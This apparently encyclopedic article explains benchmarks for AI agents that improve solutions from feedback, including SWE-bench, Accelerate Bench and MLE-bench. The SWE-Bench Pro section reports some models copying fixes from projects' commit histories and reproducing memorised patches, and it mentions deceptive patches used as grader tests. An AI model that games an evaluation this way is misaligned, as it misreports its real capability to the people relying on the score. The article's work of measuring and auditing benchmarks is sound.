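# Benchmarks that test whether AI agents improve their own solutions from feedback

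## What it means for an agent to improve its own solution

An AI agent is a language model that repeatedly takes an action, such as editing a file or running a program, and uses the result to choose its next action. Researchers compare agents on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks graded in a fixed way. Many of the best-known benchmarks test whether an agent can complete a task, such as fixing a faulty program so that it passes its tests. Others start with a solution that works, but poorly, such as a delivery route that is too long or a classifier that makes too many mistakes. The agent gets several attempts to improve it, and after each one it receives feedback, which may be a score, an error message, or a note that the solution breaks a rule.

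Benchmarks that start from a working solution are meant to measure how well an agent uses feedback, which a single pass-or-fail grade can miss. Their results are harder to interpret, because an agent with twenty attempts may beat one with a single attempt by luck alone.

### The parts of a benchmark

The task is a description of the job, including its goal, rules and data. The agent also receives a starting solution that it may change, such as a computer program, a script that trains a model, or a list of stops on a route. *OPT-BENCH* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses starting solutions that work but leave ample room for improvement. An evaluator, a program the agent cannot alter, checks each new solution against the rules and scores it. A solution that passes every check is feasible. The score is usually a scalar metric, meaning a single number such as accuracy, runtime or route length.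 A budget limits the attempts, time, computation or money the agent can use in one run, and the benchmark reports a final score when the run ends.

A language model on its own only generates text. The harness, also called a scaffold, is the software that makes it an agent. It supplies the prompts, tools and memory, runs the model in a loop, and determines how much of its earlier work the model receives when it tries again. According to Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, evaluating "an agent" means evaluating the harness and the model together. A poor score may therefore result from a weak model or from a harness that, for example, cut off the useful part of an error message.

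The starting solution affects the outcome too. In *Understanding the Challenges in Iterative Generative Optimization with LLMs*, Nie, Daull and colleagues (2026) set up the same machine-learning job as a single function and as a chain of separate functions, with equivalent instructions. They used two practice contests from Kaggle, a machine-learning competition site. In a contest about a fictional spaceship, the best of five runs from the chain beat 86.6% of leaderboard entries, against 72.7% for the single function. In a contest about house prices the order reversed, with 54.6% for the chain and 75.6% for the single function. Comparing best runs exaggerates such differences, and the average accuracies of the two forms on the spaceship task differed by only 0.04 percentage points. Even so, results from two agents that start from different code are not quite comparable.

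### The loop, step by step

A compact notation for all this comes from *Frontier-Eng* (2026), a benchmark of engineering tasks. A task consists of a context C, a starting solution x₀ and an evaluator E. The context is everything the agent may read but not change. For any solution x, the evaluator returns two values:

E(x) = (v, s)

The feasibility v is 1 if x passes every constraint check and 0 otherwise. The score s is a number, where higher is better, and it is meaningful only when v = 1.

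The run opens with an evaluation of x₀. Then, at each step t from 1 up to the budget B:

1. The agent A proposes a new solution, xₜ = A(C, Hₜ₋₁). The history Hₜ₋₁ contains every earlier solution, including x₀, together with its v and s.
2. The evaluator returns (vₜ, sₜ), and the harness adds the new solution and both values to the history.

The result of the run is the best feasible score:

max { sₜ : 0 ≤ t ≤ B and vₜ = 1 }

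Only the best attempt counts, and the maximum includes step 0, so a run can't end below its starting score or lose points by getting worse after an early peak. Infeasible attempts get no credit but still use up budget.

For example, a van delivers from a depot D to three customers, P, Q and R. The rules require it to start and end at the depot and visit each customer exactly once. The four points are the corners of a rectangle, with P 3 km north of D, R 4 km east of D, and Q opposite D, so each diagonal is 5 km. The score is the negative of the route's length, so a shorter route scores higher, and the budget is three attempts.

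| Step | Route | Constraint check | Length | Best feasible length so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | D–Q–P–R–D | feasible | 5 + 4 + 5 + 4 = 18 km | 18 km |
| 1 | D–P–R–Q–D | feasible | 3 + 5 + 3 + 5 = 16 km | 16 km |
| 2 | D–P–Q–D | infeasible: R not visited | 3 + 4 + 5 = 12 km | 16 km |
| 3 | D–P–Q–R–D | feasible | 3 + 4 + 3 + 4 = 14 km | 14 km |

At step 1 the agent reorders the stops and saves 2 km. At step 2 it finds the shortest route in the table, at 12 km, but the route skips a customer, so it does not count and the best score stays at −16. The evaluator reports that stop R is missing. At step 3 the agent keeps the step 2 route and inserts R between Q and the depot, which replaces a 5 km leg with legs of 3 km and 4 km. The final score is −14.

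A single run can't show whether the error message caused the improvement from 18 km to 14 km. The agent may have learned from the message, but four points allow only three different round trips, ignoring direction, so an agent guessing at random would soon find the 14 km one.

### Feedback during the run and the grade at the end

In the loop as written, the agent sees the same scores that determine its result. Benchmark designers often separate feedback, which is whatever the agent learns about an attempt before making the next one, from the final grade, which is the published result.

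If the evaluator had answered step 2 with only the word "infeasible", the agent would have had to find the missing stop itself. If the evaluator had sent back nothing at any step, the published result would still be a length in kilometres, so the grade would be detailed even though the agent got no feedback. SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of bug reports from popular Python projects, combines a coarse grade with detailed feedback. As Anthropic describes it, a solution passes only if it fixes the failing tests without breaking existing ones, so each task is graded pass or fail. But while working, a coding agent can run the program and read the error trace, a message showing where and why the program failed.

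In *VeRO* (Ursekar, Shanker and colleagues, 2026), a coding agent improves the harness of a second agent. The paper models feedback mathematically as a separate function, the observation interface, which controls what the coding agent sees of past attempts. This function determines which old versions the coding agent can inspect, whether it reads full logs or summary statistics, and whether it sees individual examples or only averages. The coding agent cannot access the final test data. Ursekar and colleagues require the same interface for every agent they compare, since otherwise one agent could win by having better information.

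Grading a run on data separate from the feedback can change whether the agent counts as having improved. In *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) studied agents on programming-contest problems that have a public score, visible during the run, and a private score, used for the final judging. On one problem, two systems both raised their public scores, but on the private tests OpenEvolve gained 1,606 rating points while ShinkaEvolve lost 1,610.

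### Three things called self-improvement

Researchers use "self-improvement" for at least three different changes: an agent may revise its solution, rewrite its own harness, or change its underlying model. To distinguish them, Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, describe an agent as a pair (θ, Σ), where θ is the model's weights, the numbers set by training, and Σ is the harness. The system also keeps temporary state, such as the attempts so far and half-finished plans, which it typically discards when the task ends. Ren and colleagues reserve the term self-improvement for lasting changes to θ or Σ.

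By that definition, the agent with the van has not improved itself, because the same model in the same harness will start from nothing the next time it runs. Li and colleagues, however, apply the word to this kind of revision within a task. The disagreement is partly about wording, but it matters in practice because success at revising one solution is no evidence that the agent will do better on the next task.

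In *Self-Harness* (2026), from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, an agent rewrites its own harness. It looks for patterns in its failures, proposes small edits, and keeps an edit only after it passes regression tests, which check that what worked before still works. The share of tasks passed rose for each of three models on each of three benchmarks, including on tasks outside the set used for the edits. The largest relative gain was 132%, though the agents began with a minimal harness, which leaves a lot of room for large percentage gains.

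*SIA* (Hebbar, Manawat and colleagues, 2026) combined harness edits with training of the weights. One of its tasks was to pick the right criminal charge, out of 191, from the facts of a Chinese court case. Harness edits raised accuracy from 13.5% to 50.0%, and training then raised it to 70.1%. The harness is hard to separate from the solution here, because the harness edits centred on building and tuning a conventional text classifier, which another benchmark might well count as the solution. The 70.1% is also likely inflated, because the training reward came from running the generated scripts on the same test cases used for the final score.

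A model can also change its weights without training, by writing new values directly into them. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) had a 27-billion-parameter model do this, giving it access to its weights, its graded answers to practice problems and a limited number of test runs. Its best edit raised accuracy by 6.6 percentage points on 490 mathematics problems it had not seen. In five of the first eight sessions that checked an edit on reserved problems, the model withdrew the edit and kept its original weights.

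The formal loop fits all of these cases, since x can be a route, a harness or a set of weights. The cases differ in how long the change lasts and what it affects. Benchmarks such as OPT-BENCH hold the model and the harness fixed during a run, so only the solution and the history change. This makes it easier to trace a gain to the use of feedback, although the gain could also come from extra attempts.

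### A short history of the loop

Early versions had no outside evaluator. *Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) had one model write a draft, criticise it and revise it, for up to four rounds. Across seven tasks, the final versions beat single drafts by about 20 percentage points on average. Specific criticism helped more than generic advice or none. On a task that involved speeding up slow code, the model improved 27.5% of the programs when given its own specific comments, 26.0% when given generic advice to make the code more efficient, and 24.8% when given no comments. On a task that involved reversing the sentiment of a text, the corresponding scores were 43.2, 31.2 and 0.

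In mathematics, the method barely improved results, raising GPT-4's score from 92.9% to 93.1%. The difficulty was in finding errors, as ChatGPT responded "everything looks good" to 94% of its own solutions. When an outside source indicated that an answer was wrong, the gain grew to more than 5 points. This is a good reason to use an evaluator separate from the model, at least for tasks where a wrong answer can look right.

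*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) divides the work among an actor that makes the attempt, an evaluator that scores it, and a model that uses the outcome to write a short lesson for the next attempt. The weights stay fixed, and the harness usually keeps only the latest one to three lessons. On questions about Wikipedia articles, the evaluator reported only whether an answer was right. Agents without lessons solved none of the questions they had failed the first time, however often they retried. In a comparison meant to isolate the effect of the lessons, agents that had them gained 8 percentage points more than agents that saw only the record of their last attempt.

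FunSearch, introduced in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023), moved the loop from test questions to open problems. It pairs a fixed model with an evaluator and a starting program, which can be trivial. FunSearch stores working programs in a database. Each prompt contains two of them, in order of score, and the model writes a new version. FunSearch discards programs that crash or produce invalid output, so the model gets no feedback on why they failed. The cap set problem is to find the largest set of grid points with no three in a line. In eight dimensions, FunSearch found a set of 512 points after roughly a million samples, the largest known at the time.

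*AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ et al., 2025) kept FunSearch's evaluator and database but let the models edit whole files and see the results of running earlier programs. It found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, the first advance on Strassen's method for this case in 56 years. It needed thousands of samples, while FunSearch had used millions. AlphaEvolve had richer feedback, but it also had stronger models and much longer evaluations, so comparing the two systems cannot show how much each difference contributed.

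*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) lists open-source successors built on the same plan, among them OpenEvolve, ShinkaEvolve and DeepEvolve. In 2026 the Google engineer Laurynas Tamulevičius announced AlphaEvolve's general release on Google's cloud service. Li and colleagues drew on AlphaEvolve for the harness in OPT-BENCH, but they used the loop to test self-improvement. A mathematician can accept a new construction however the system found it, but such a test must also establish whether the feedback helped produce it.

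## Coding benchmarks: passing tests and running faster

SWE-bench, the best-known benchmark for coding agents, consists of real coding problems that programmers have already solved. On GitHub, a website that hosts code, users of open-source projects open issues to report faults or request features. To resolve an issue, a programmer submits a pull request, a proposed change to the code that often includes tests of the new behaviour. *SWE-bench* (2023) took 2,294 tasks from 12 popular Python projects, pairing issues with the pull requests that resolved them.

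### From an issue to a grade

One task comes from Django, a toolkit for building websites. Its login function queried the database even when nobody had entered a username, and the issue asks for this to stop. A run on the task goes as follows:

1. The harness gives the agent the text of the issue and the repository, meaning all the project's files, as they stood before the fix.
2. The agent searches the files, edits them and submits a patch, which is a list of changed lines. Django's own patch added two lines that make the function stop at once if the username or password is missing.
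3. The evaluator applies the agent's patch and runs tests that fail on the old code and should pass once the fault is gone. For this issue, such a test could count the database queries during a login without a username.
4. The evaluator also runs regression tests, so an agent can't repair the login by breaking something else.

A task counts as resolved only if every test passes, and the published score is the percentage of tasks resolved. The agent's patch doesn't have to match the original. The agent works without seeing either set of tests, according to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026).

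While it works, the agent has to generate its own feedback, for example by writing and running a small test that reproduces the fault. The top model on the leaderboard in Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* takes nearly ten minutes and uses about 1.09 million tokens (word fragments) on each task. The grade depends only on whether the final patch passes every test, so an agent that finds the fix at once scores the same as one that finds it after ten failed tries, and an agent whose patch passes nine tests out of ten scores the same as one that does nothing. Measuring how much test output helps requires an experiment that varies that output, which researchers have done on SWE-bench Lite, a subset of 300 tasks.

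### SWE-bench Verified near its ceiling

In 2023 the best model, Claude 2, resolved 1.96% of the original SWE-bench tasks. Some of the tasks were unfair, so OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of them, with three engineers reviewing each task. In August 2024 it released 500 tasks that had passed the review as SWE-bench Verified. Scores on this subset became the standard figure in announcements of new models.

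Vals AI, a company that tests models, runs nearly all of them in mini-SWE-agent, a minimal harness whose only tool is a command line. As of September 1, 2026, Claude Opus 5 led with 97.0%, followed by DeepSeek V4 Pro with 96.4% and GPT-5.6 Sol with 96.2%. Long tasks are no longer very difficult for these models, which resolved between 90% and 100% of the 42 tasks rated at one to four hours of work. Vals AI has since archived the benchmark as saturated and no longer runs new models on it.

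At this level, the harness can affect scores more than the choice of model. GPT-5.5 resolved 82.6% of tasks in mini-SWE-agent but 76.4% in Codex, OpenAI's own coding harness, a larger gap than the one between first and tenth place on the leaderboard. The research organisation Epoch AI reports in *SWE-bench Verified* that scores rose significantly when it upgraded its harness, test environments and token limits in February 2026. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) reports that the computing resources allotted to a run can shift scores on a similar benchmark by more than the few points that often separate the top models.

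The tests are a bigger problem. OpenAI audited the 138 Verified tasks that its model o3 had not consistently solved in 64 runs, with at least six engineers reviewing each, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests were too narrow, requiring details that the issue never mentions. One task is to make pylint, a tool that checks Python code, read type hints when it draws diagrams. The tests import a function named `get_annotation`, so a working patch that uses any other name fails with an import error. In another 18.8%, the tests were too wide, checking behaviour outside the task. A task from the mathematics library SymPy describes one fault in a root-finding function, but the original pull request fixed three, and the tests check all three.

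The top scores are higher than these figures would suggest. About 82 of the benchmark's 500 tasks (16%) are flawed, and OpenAI considers them extremely difficult or impossible even for the most capable model or human. An agent that solved only the other tasks would score about 84%. Claude Opus 5 failed only 15 tasks, so it must have passed at least 67 of the flawed ones. Stronger models may be better at guessing what a project's maintainers would name a function. Some of the flaws may also have been less serious than the reviewers thought, but models may have memorized the answers.

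OpenAI found evidence of such memory in its model GPT-5.2, which solved 31 tasks that the auditors had judged almost impossible. The tests for one Django task require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the issue doesn't explicitly ask for. The model's written reasoning included the fact that Django had introduced a parameter of that name around version 4.1.

For a broader check, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models over 15 turns per task, using varied prompts to elicit what they had memorized. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could each reproduce the original fix or the exact wording of the issue for some tasks. Claude quoted a programmer's comment from the changed code word for word. Gemini produced details of both the issue and the fix from a task's ID alone. GPT-5 had access to the fixes, so a separate model checked whether its questions revealed them. The published examples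 show that all three models were trained on some of the tasks, but not how many points this added to any score.

This kind of contamination, where test material ends up in the training data, is especially a problem for measuring how agents use feedback, because an agent that has memorized the patch can skip the cycle of running code, failing and revising.

### SWE-Bench Pro and its replacements

OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores in February 2026 and recommended Scale AI's SWE-Bench Pro instead. SWE-Bench Pro has 731 public tasks in Python, Go, TypeScript and JavaScript, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*. Its grading works the same way as SWE-bench's.

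OpenAI withdrew the recommendation less than five months later, in July, when it published a second audit. The best score on the public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In the audit, an automatic filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks. Researchers working with AI agents judged 200 of these to be broken, while panels of five engineers judged 249 to be broken, or 34.1% of the benchmark. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. An independent audit described in the LessWrong post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* had put the share of unsolvable tasks at 15–24%.

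The two estimates differ partly because they count different things. A task can be broken and still solvable, for instance if its tests are so thin that an incomplete fix passes. The engineers in OpenAI's audit found this fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, more often than any other fault. Narrow and wide tests lower agents' scores and thin tests raise them, so nobody can correct a published score by adding or subtracting a fixed amount.

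Some agents also looked up the answers rather than remembering them. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the testing company Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro from its rankings because some models copied fixes from the projects' commit histories, the logs of past changes.

Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, points out that OpenAI published the share of broken tasks in SWE-Bench Pro but not a list of them, so other researchers can't recompute old scores on the sound tasks alone. Ganhotra wants every leaderboard to include its audit results, its checks for leaked answers and a separate score for any cleaner part of the benchmark. OpenAI itself noted evidence of memorisation beside GPT-5.5's SWE-Bench Pro score in the model's launch announcement.

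Newer benchmarks try to avoid both faults by having engineers write the tasks. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Pigott, 2026) contains 100 change requests for 87 open-source projects. The typical request is 148 words long, and the typical reference solution changes 471 lines. Each task has its own weighted criteria, so a partly successful patch earns partial credit unless it has a defect that a maintainer would refuse to accept. Before release, Pigott checked that the reference solution scores 1 and the untouched repository scores 0. Nearly half the tasks come with deliberately lazy or deceptive patches that the grader has to classify correctly. Pigott published only 24 tasks to limit contamination.

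Over five runs per model, Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 67.3% and GPT-6 Astra 63.7%, a difference that was not statistically significant. Claude Fable 5.1 followed with 46.5%. The scores are low partly because Pigott chose the final tasks for being hard for current models. The median number of steps per run ranged from 33 for one model to 166 for another and had little relation to the score. Because the models differ in many other ways, this comparison can't isolate the value of an extra step.

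Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) takes a similar approach, with criteria for judging whether a maintainer would merge the change. A patch that fails a blocking criterion scores zero. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 45.5%, compared with 54.6% on the easier version 1.1, and GPT-6 Astra scored 42.8%, compared with 53.3%. Cognition sells a coding agent, Devin, so it has a commercial interest in how people measure such tools.

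### Benchmarks that time the program

Partial credit brings these newer benchmarks closer to a scalar metric, but they still grade whether a change does what someone asked for. Speed benchmarks start from code that already works, and the agent's task is to make it run faster. *SWE-fficiency* (2025) uses the term "pass-to-pass" for this setup, in which the tests pass before the agent changes the code and must still pass afterwards. The usual measure is the speedup, the old runtime divided by the new one, so a program that drops from 60 seconds to 20 has a speedup of 3×.

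AlgoTune applies the idea to small, self-contained pieces of numerical code. Epoch AI describes it as a set of 154 tasks from domain experts, including file compression, encryption and several standard problems in linear algebra and optimisation. The agent edits its code, runs it, profiles it to see where the time goes, and checks that the output is correct. It repeats this until it has used up a fixed budget, and the harness keeps the fastest valid version. AlgoTune compares that version's speed with an implementation from an established library such as SciPy or scikit-learn, and reports the harmonic mean of the speedups.

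Unlike SWE-bench, this design makes repeated improvement part of the task. The agent can measure its progress after every edit and loses nothing if a later edit turns out badly. The score also shows how much faster a solver runs, which a pass-or-fail grade would not. A Stanford group converted the results to pass or fail to analyse them alongside other benchmarks. Stanford AIMS Lab's *AlgoTune* counts any speedup of at least 1.0× as a pass, so a solver that only matches the library gets the same grade as one that runs fifty times faster.

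Real programs are larger than AlgoTune's functions, and an agent has to find the slow part before it can improve it. Three benchmarks test this with tasks built from optimisations that human programmers have already made. Each task in *GSO* (2025) has a snapshot of a codebase, a script to build it, tests that measure speed and correctness, and the human change that sets the target. GSO's leaderboard counts a task as solved if a single attempt passes the correctness tests and reaches at least 95% of the human speedup. This reduces a continuous measurement to pass or fail, though the leaderboard also shows how the results change with a stricter or looser threshold.

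SWE-fficiency has 498 tasks from nine widely used repositories, mostly in Python. Each task includes a workload, which is a specific job for the code to run, and an expert's patch that makes the job considerably faster. The correctness tests cover the parts of the code that the expert changed. The agent gets the workload and has to find the bottleneck itself.

FormulaCode times each change on many workloads, which reveals when a change speeds up one operation but slows down several others. It has 957 performance bottlenecks from scientific Python projects, with an average of 264.6 community-maintained workloads per task, according to the abstract of *Evaluating Agentic Optimization on Large Codebases*. In tests with GPT-5, Claude 4.0 Sonnet and other 2025 models, the full paper, *FormulaCode* (2026), found that agents were better at speeding up single functions than whole repositories.

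A human patch proves that the code can run faster and indicates by how much. Its speed serves as a reference score, which researchers use to calculate the gap closed, meaning the share of the expert's improvement in speed that the agent achieves. But these patches are public, like the fixes in SWE-bench, so a model may have seen them in training. They can also be unreliable references. *Accelerate Bench* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Chen, Sun and colleagues, who replayed the reference patches of such benchmarks on several machines and found that many tasks did not consistently meet the benchmarks' own validity rules.

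Accelerate Bench, from the technology company Tencent and several universities, does not use a human-written patch. It specifies what the program must do and lets the agent decide how to make it faster. The agent may change the algorithm, the code, the libraries or the settings for building and running the program. The table compares the five designs.

| Benchmark | What must run faster | What the result is compared with |
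|---|---|---|
| AlgoTune | a self-contained numerical function | an implementation from a standard library |
| GSO | a codebase, timed by performance tests | a programmer's earlier optimisation |
| SWE-fficiency | a repository running a supplied workload | an expert's patch |
| FormulaCode | a repository running hundreds of workloads | an expert's patch |
| Accelerate Bench | a complete application from start to finish | the program as the agent received it |

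Accelerate Bench has no human solution for comparison, so it can't measure how close an agent came to what an expert would achieve. Its speedups also depend on how well tuned the starting program was. But the lack of a human solution also means that an agent can't score well by recalling one particular patch, and that it gets full credit for an idea no human optimiser had tried.

### How Accelerate Bench works

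The benchmark has 32 tasks from eight areas of scientific computing, which Liu and colleagues adapted from six supercomputing competitions. They based 29 tasks on applications used in the competitions and wrote the other three around a competition's theme. Every task runs on a single machine with four to eight processor cores and at most 32 gigabytes of memory. The original jobs could occupy a cluster of computers for hours, so the researchers shrank the inputs enough for an agent to test its work repeatedly.

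In one task the agent speeds up SU2, a program that simulates the flow of air around a wing. The agent may edit the solver, the shared libraries and the compiler settings, but each run must still complete all 250 rounds of the calculation on a mesh of 10,216 elements and produce five full snapshots of the flow.

An agent has eight hours per task and can call a public test as often as it likes in that time. The test rebuilds the program, runs it on a few inputs (usually two) and checks the output. It then reports whether the program is correct and how long it took, or which step failed. In most tasks it also gives the original program's runtime or the speedup so far. The agent therefore gets a scalar metric and a constraint check after each attempt, but it never sees the checking code.

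When the run ends, a private verifier rebuilds the submitted program and tests it on other inputs of the same kind, typically four. Some are larger than the public ones, and some are newly generated at random. For SU2, the verifier changes the airspeed and the wing's angle. A trick that works only on the public inputs therefore earns less credit or none.

The measured time covers the whole job, apart from building the program and one-time preparation. In a task that generates text with a small language model, this includes loading the model, generating the text, saving progress and recovering from the saved copy in a new process. Doubling the speed of a step that takes 10% of the time therefore saves only 5% of the total. If an agent leaves out the recovery, it fails the correctness check. The researchers tested the verifier with 14 prepared programs for two of the tasks, and it accepted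 every valid program and rejected all eight invalid ones.

For a program with runtime T, where the original took time B, the reward is

r = C × max(0, 1 − T/B)

C is 1 if the program passes every check and 0 otherwise. The reward is the share of the original runtime that the agent saves. If the original takes 100 seconds, a correct program that takes 80 seconds earns 0.2, and one that takes 10 earns 0.9. A correct program that is slower than the original earns 0. An agent's overall score is its average reward over the 32 tasks, as a percentage.

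Under this formula, moderate speedups earn most of the reward. Going from the original speed to 2× adds 0.5 to the reward, while going from 10× to 100× adds only 0.09.

Accelerate Bench counts only the final submission, so an agent that ruins a good program in the last hour has to notice and go back to the earlier version. In the loop from *Frontier-Eng*, a run keeps its best score automatically.

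### Why the speedup separates agents and correctness does not

Liu and colleagues tested 16 agents on the current version of the benchmark, with one scored run per task. Three of the OpenAI models ran in Codex and the other models ran in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding harness, so each score reflects both the model and its harness. Scores ranged from 25.5% for Tencent's Hy3 to 67.4% for Claude Sonnet 5.5. Claude Opus 5.5 came second with 59.4% and GPT-6.1 Sol third with 49.2%.

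Of the 512 final submissions, 472 (92%) were correct, and each agent produced correct programs for between 26 and 32 tasks. This is unsurprising because the agents were given working programs. An agent that changed nothing would be correct on every task but score close to zero. When Liu and colleagues ran the 32 original programs through the verifier, timing noise alone gave them a combined score of 0.4%.

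A count of correct programs can even put agents in the wrong order:

| Agent | Correct programs (of 32) | At least 1.25× faster | At least 2× faster | At least 10× faster | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 32 | 32 | 23 | 4 | 67.4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 28 | 27 | 22 | 5 | 59.4% |
| Kimi K3 | 28 | 22 | 13 | 4 | 42.5% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 32 | 24 | 8 | 1 | 37.9% |

GPT-6.1 Terra made no errors but doubled the speed of only eight programs. Kimi K3 failed four tasks but finished ahead because it made larger gains on the rest. GPT-6.1 Terra would have tied with Claude Sonnet 5.5 for first place under SWE-bench's rule, which scores only whether the tests pass.

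The two Claude agents each at least doubled the speed of 22 or more programs, while the other fourteen agents each did so for 8 to 17. Of the 412 correct programs those fourteen produced, 125 were less than 1.25× faster than the original, compared with only one from the two Claude agents combined.

Anthropic's safety system stopped Claude Opus 5.5's runs on three tasks because it flagged their content as cybersecurity or biology work, and the benchmark counted those runs as failures. On the other 29 tasks, the agent averaged 65.6%, close to the leader.

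Small differences in the ranking mean little. When the researchers scored the same finished programs again, an agent's score moved by about 1.5 points, partly because some programs were so close to the limit of numerical accuracy that they passed one check but failed the next. New runs by the same agent varied more, with standard deviations of 2.5 points for GPT-6 Astra and 4.4 for Tencent's Hy4-Preview. Below the two Claude agents, the gaps between neighbours in the ranking are all too small to show which agent is better. Claude Sonnet 5.5's lead over every agent from another company is much more certain, at 13.4 points or more even at the low end of the statistical range.

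Most of the agents' gains came from changes they had to find for themselves, rather than from standard settings for building and running the programs. Liu and colleagues tested this with a fixed recipe that changes only those settings. The recipe scored 3.85%, and a little under half of that came from GROMACS, a program that simulates molecules, which became 2.2× faster. In eight other tasks, the compiler's highest optimisation level changed the numerical output and failed the public test. When Liu and colleagues measured the agents against programs with the recipe already applied, the agents' scores fell by only 0.5 to 2.4 points.

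### How the programs changed during a run

The ranking shows agents' results after eight hours. To find out how agents reached their results, the researchers analysed 480 complete records from five weaker agents on the benchmark's first version. Each agent had attempted every task three times. AI models labelled the actions in these records, and people checked samples of the labels.

In 31 runs, the researchers could compare at least two correct versions of a program timed in the same way. The last correct version was more than 5% faster than the first in 19 of these runs. In the other 12, the gain was 5% or less, or the program became slower. Only 36 of the 70 steps from one correct version to the next made the program faster. Of those 36, 26 set a new best for the run, and the other ten regained speed that the agent had lost earlier.

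These histories cover only seven applications, and most versions were timed only once, so some of the smaller gains and losses may be noise. They also leave out runs without two comparable correct versions. Still, nearly half the steps did not increase speed, so an agent that always built on its latest version would often have built on a worse one. In 206 of the 480 runs, the agent restored an earlier version or chose among several, and it cited earlier feedback in 93% of the turns where it did so.

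Progress is uneven partly because the value of a change can depend on other changes. In a program that simulates quantum computers, an agent had postponed loading some large libraries until the program needed them. The researchers switched this change and two others on and off in different combinations. Alone, it made the program 1.01× faster, because the program needed the libraries anyway. Once another change had sent more of the work to a method that doesn't use the libraries, postponing their loading made the program about 6.4× faster. An agent that tried the postponement first would have seen almost no improvement in its score and might reasonably have discarded it.

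Settings can hide a good change in the same way. The researchers ran one GROMACS submission under four combinations of build and runtime settings without changing its code, and its speedup ranged from 0.29× to 2.12×. In a fluid simulation, an agent's parallel program took 11 minutes with the default number of threads and 1.5 seconds with four. The default was based on all 192 processors of the host machine, although the task could use only a few of them. Liu and colleagues estimate from a sample they checked by hand that this kind of dependency affected the speed or correctness of an optimisation in about half of all runs.

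An agent can't always tell from its score alone why a result is disappointing. In a linear algebra task, an agent optimised a multiplication routine, then compared the compiled program with the earlier one and found that they were identical. The application called a different routine, so the new code had never run. The agent then moved its optimisation to the routine that was in use.

More testing did not reliably bring better results. All five agents tested more often towards the end of a run, and Hy3 had the highest share of tests at that stage, but it reached a speedup of 1.25× in only 16 of its 96 runs, fewer than any other agent. Agents produced a correct program at least 1.25× faster than the original in 11.5% of runs with no sign of timing or profiling, 37.1% of runs with timing alone and 44.6% of runs with profiling. But better models measure more often, and some tasks are easier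 to measure. When the researchers adjusted for these differences, runs with timing alone earned 4.4 percentage points more reward than runs without any measurement. The 95% interval was −4.0 to 12.8 points, so the true effect could be zero.

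## Machine-learning engineering benchmarks

Machine-learning engineering is the work of preparing data, training models on it and checking how well they predict. *MLE-bench* (Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024), the best-known benchmark of this work, turned 75 past Kaggle competitions into tasks. An agent never learns its score during the run, whereas on Accelerate Bench it can time its program as often as it likes.

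In a typical Kaggle competition, the organiser publishes training data with the answers and test data without them. Competitors train a model, submit its predictions for the test data and move up or down a leaderboard. Chan and colleagues, who worked at OpenAI, started from 5,673 completed competitions, dropped those that Kaggle's users had organised, and screened the other 586 by hand. The 75 they kept include competitions to recognise dog breeds in photos, predict how fast mRNA vaccines degrade, and read ancient scrolls. They rated 22 as low in complexity, meaning an experienced engineer could write a sensible solution in under two hours, excluding model training. They estimated two to ten hours for another 38 and more than ten for the remaining 15.

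### From a competition to a medal

A run on the dog-breed competition goes as follows:

1. The agent receives the competition's description and data. Kaggle often keeps the test answers secret even after a competition ends, so Chan and colleagues usually set aside 10% of the public training data as a new hidden test. Here that takes about 1,000 of the 10,222 labelled photos.
2. The agent has 24 hours on a machine with one A10 GPU, a mid-range chip for training models. It has to produce a file with a prediction for every test photo. The predictions must come from a model the agent has trained, because a language model might simply remember some of the answers.
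3. The agent can send its file to a validation server at any time. The server replies that the file is valid, or returns an error message that explains what is wrong with it.
4. After the run, the evaluator scores the file with the competition's own metric and looks up where that score would have placed on the leaderboard.

Kaggle keeps a public leaderboard during a competition and a private one, based on different test data, for the final ranking. Chan and colleagues used the private leaderboard because competitors sometimes tune their models so closely to the public test data that the gains don't carry over to other data.

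The evaluator then applies Kaggle's rules for medals. The top 10% earn at least a bronze medal in a competition with at least 1,000 teams, as do the top 40% in one with fewer than 250. The published score is the percentage of attempts that earn a medal of any colour. A score of 100% would be extraordinary for a person, since only nine people had won medals in 75 different competitions as of October 2024. But agents have an advantage over the people on those leaderboards, many of whom competed years earlier with older methods.

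### The agent has to measure its own progress

People on Kaggle can often submit up to five times a day and see a public score each time. MLE-bench agents get less feedback because the validation server returns the feasibility v but not the score s (in the notation from *Frontier-Eng*).

To find out whether a change helped, an agent has to build a validation set. It holds back some of its labelled data, trains on the rest, and scores the model's predictions on the part it held back. With the dog photos, it might train on 7,400 and hold back 1,800.

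An agent can easily choose a validation split that doesn't match the hidden test. In one competition, on predicting how a lung disease progresses, the patients in the hidden test don't appear in the training data. If an agent splits the measurements at random, the same patients end up on both sides of its split. The model can then do well by learning those patients' peculiarities, and the agent's own score comes out too high. Another competition uses the final week of a clothing retailer's sales as its test, so a random sample of earlier weeks would also be a poor guide.

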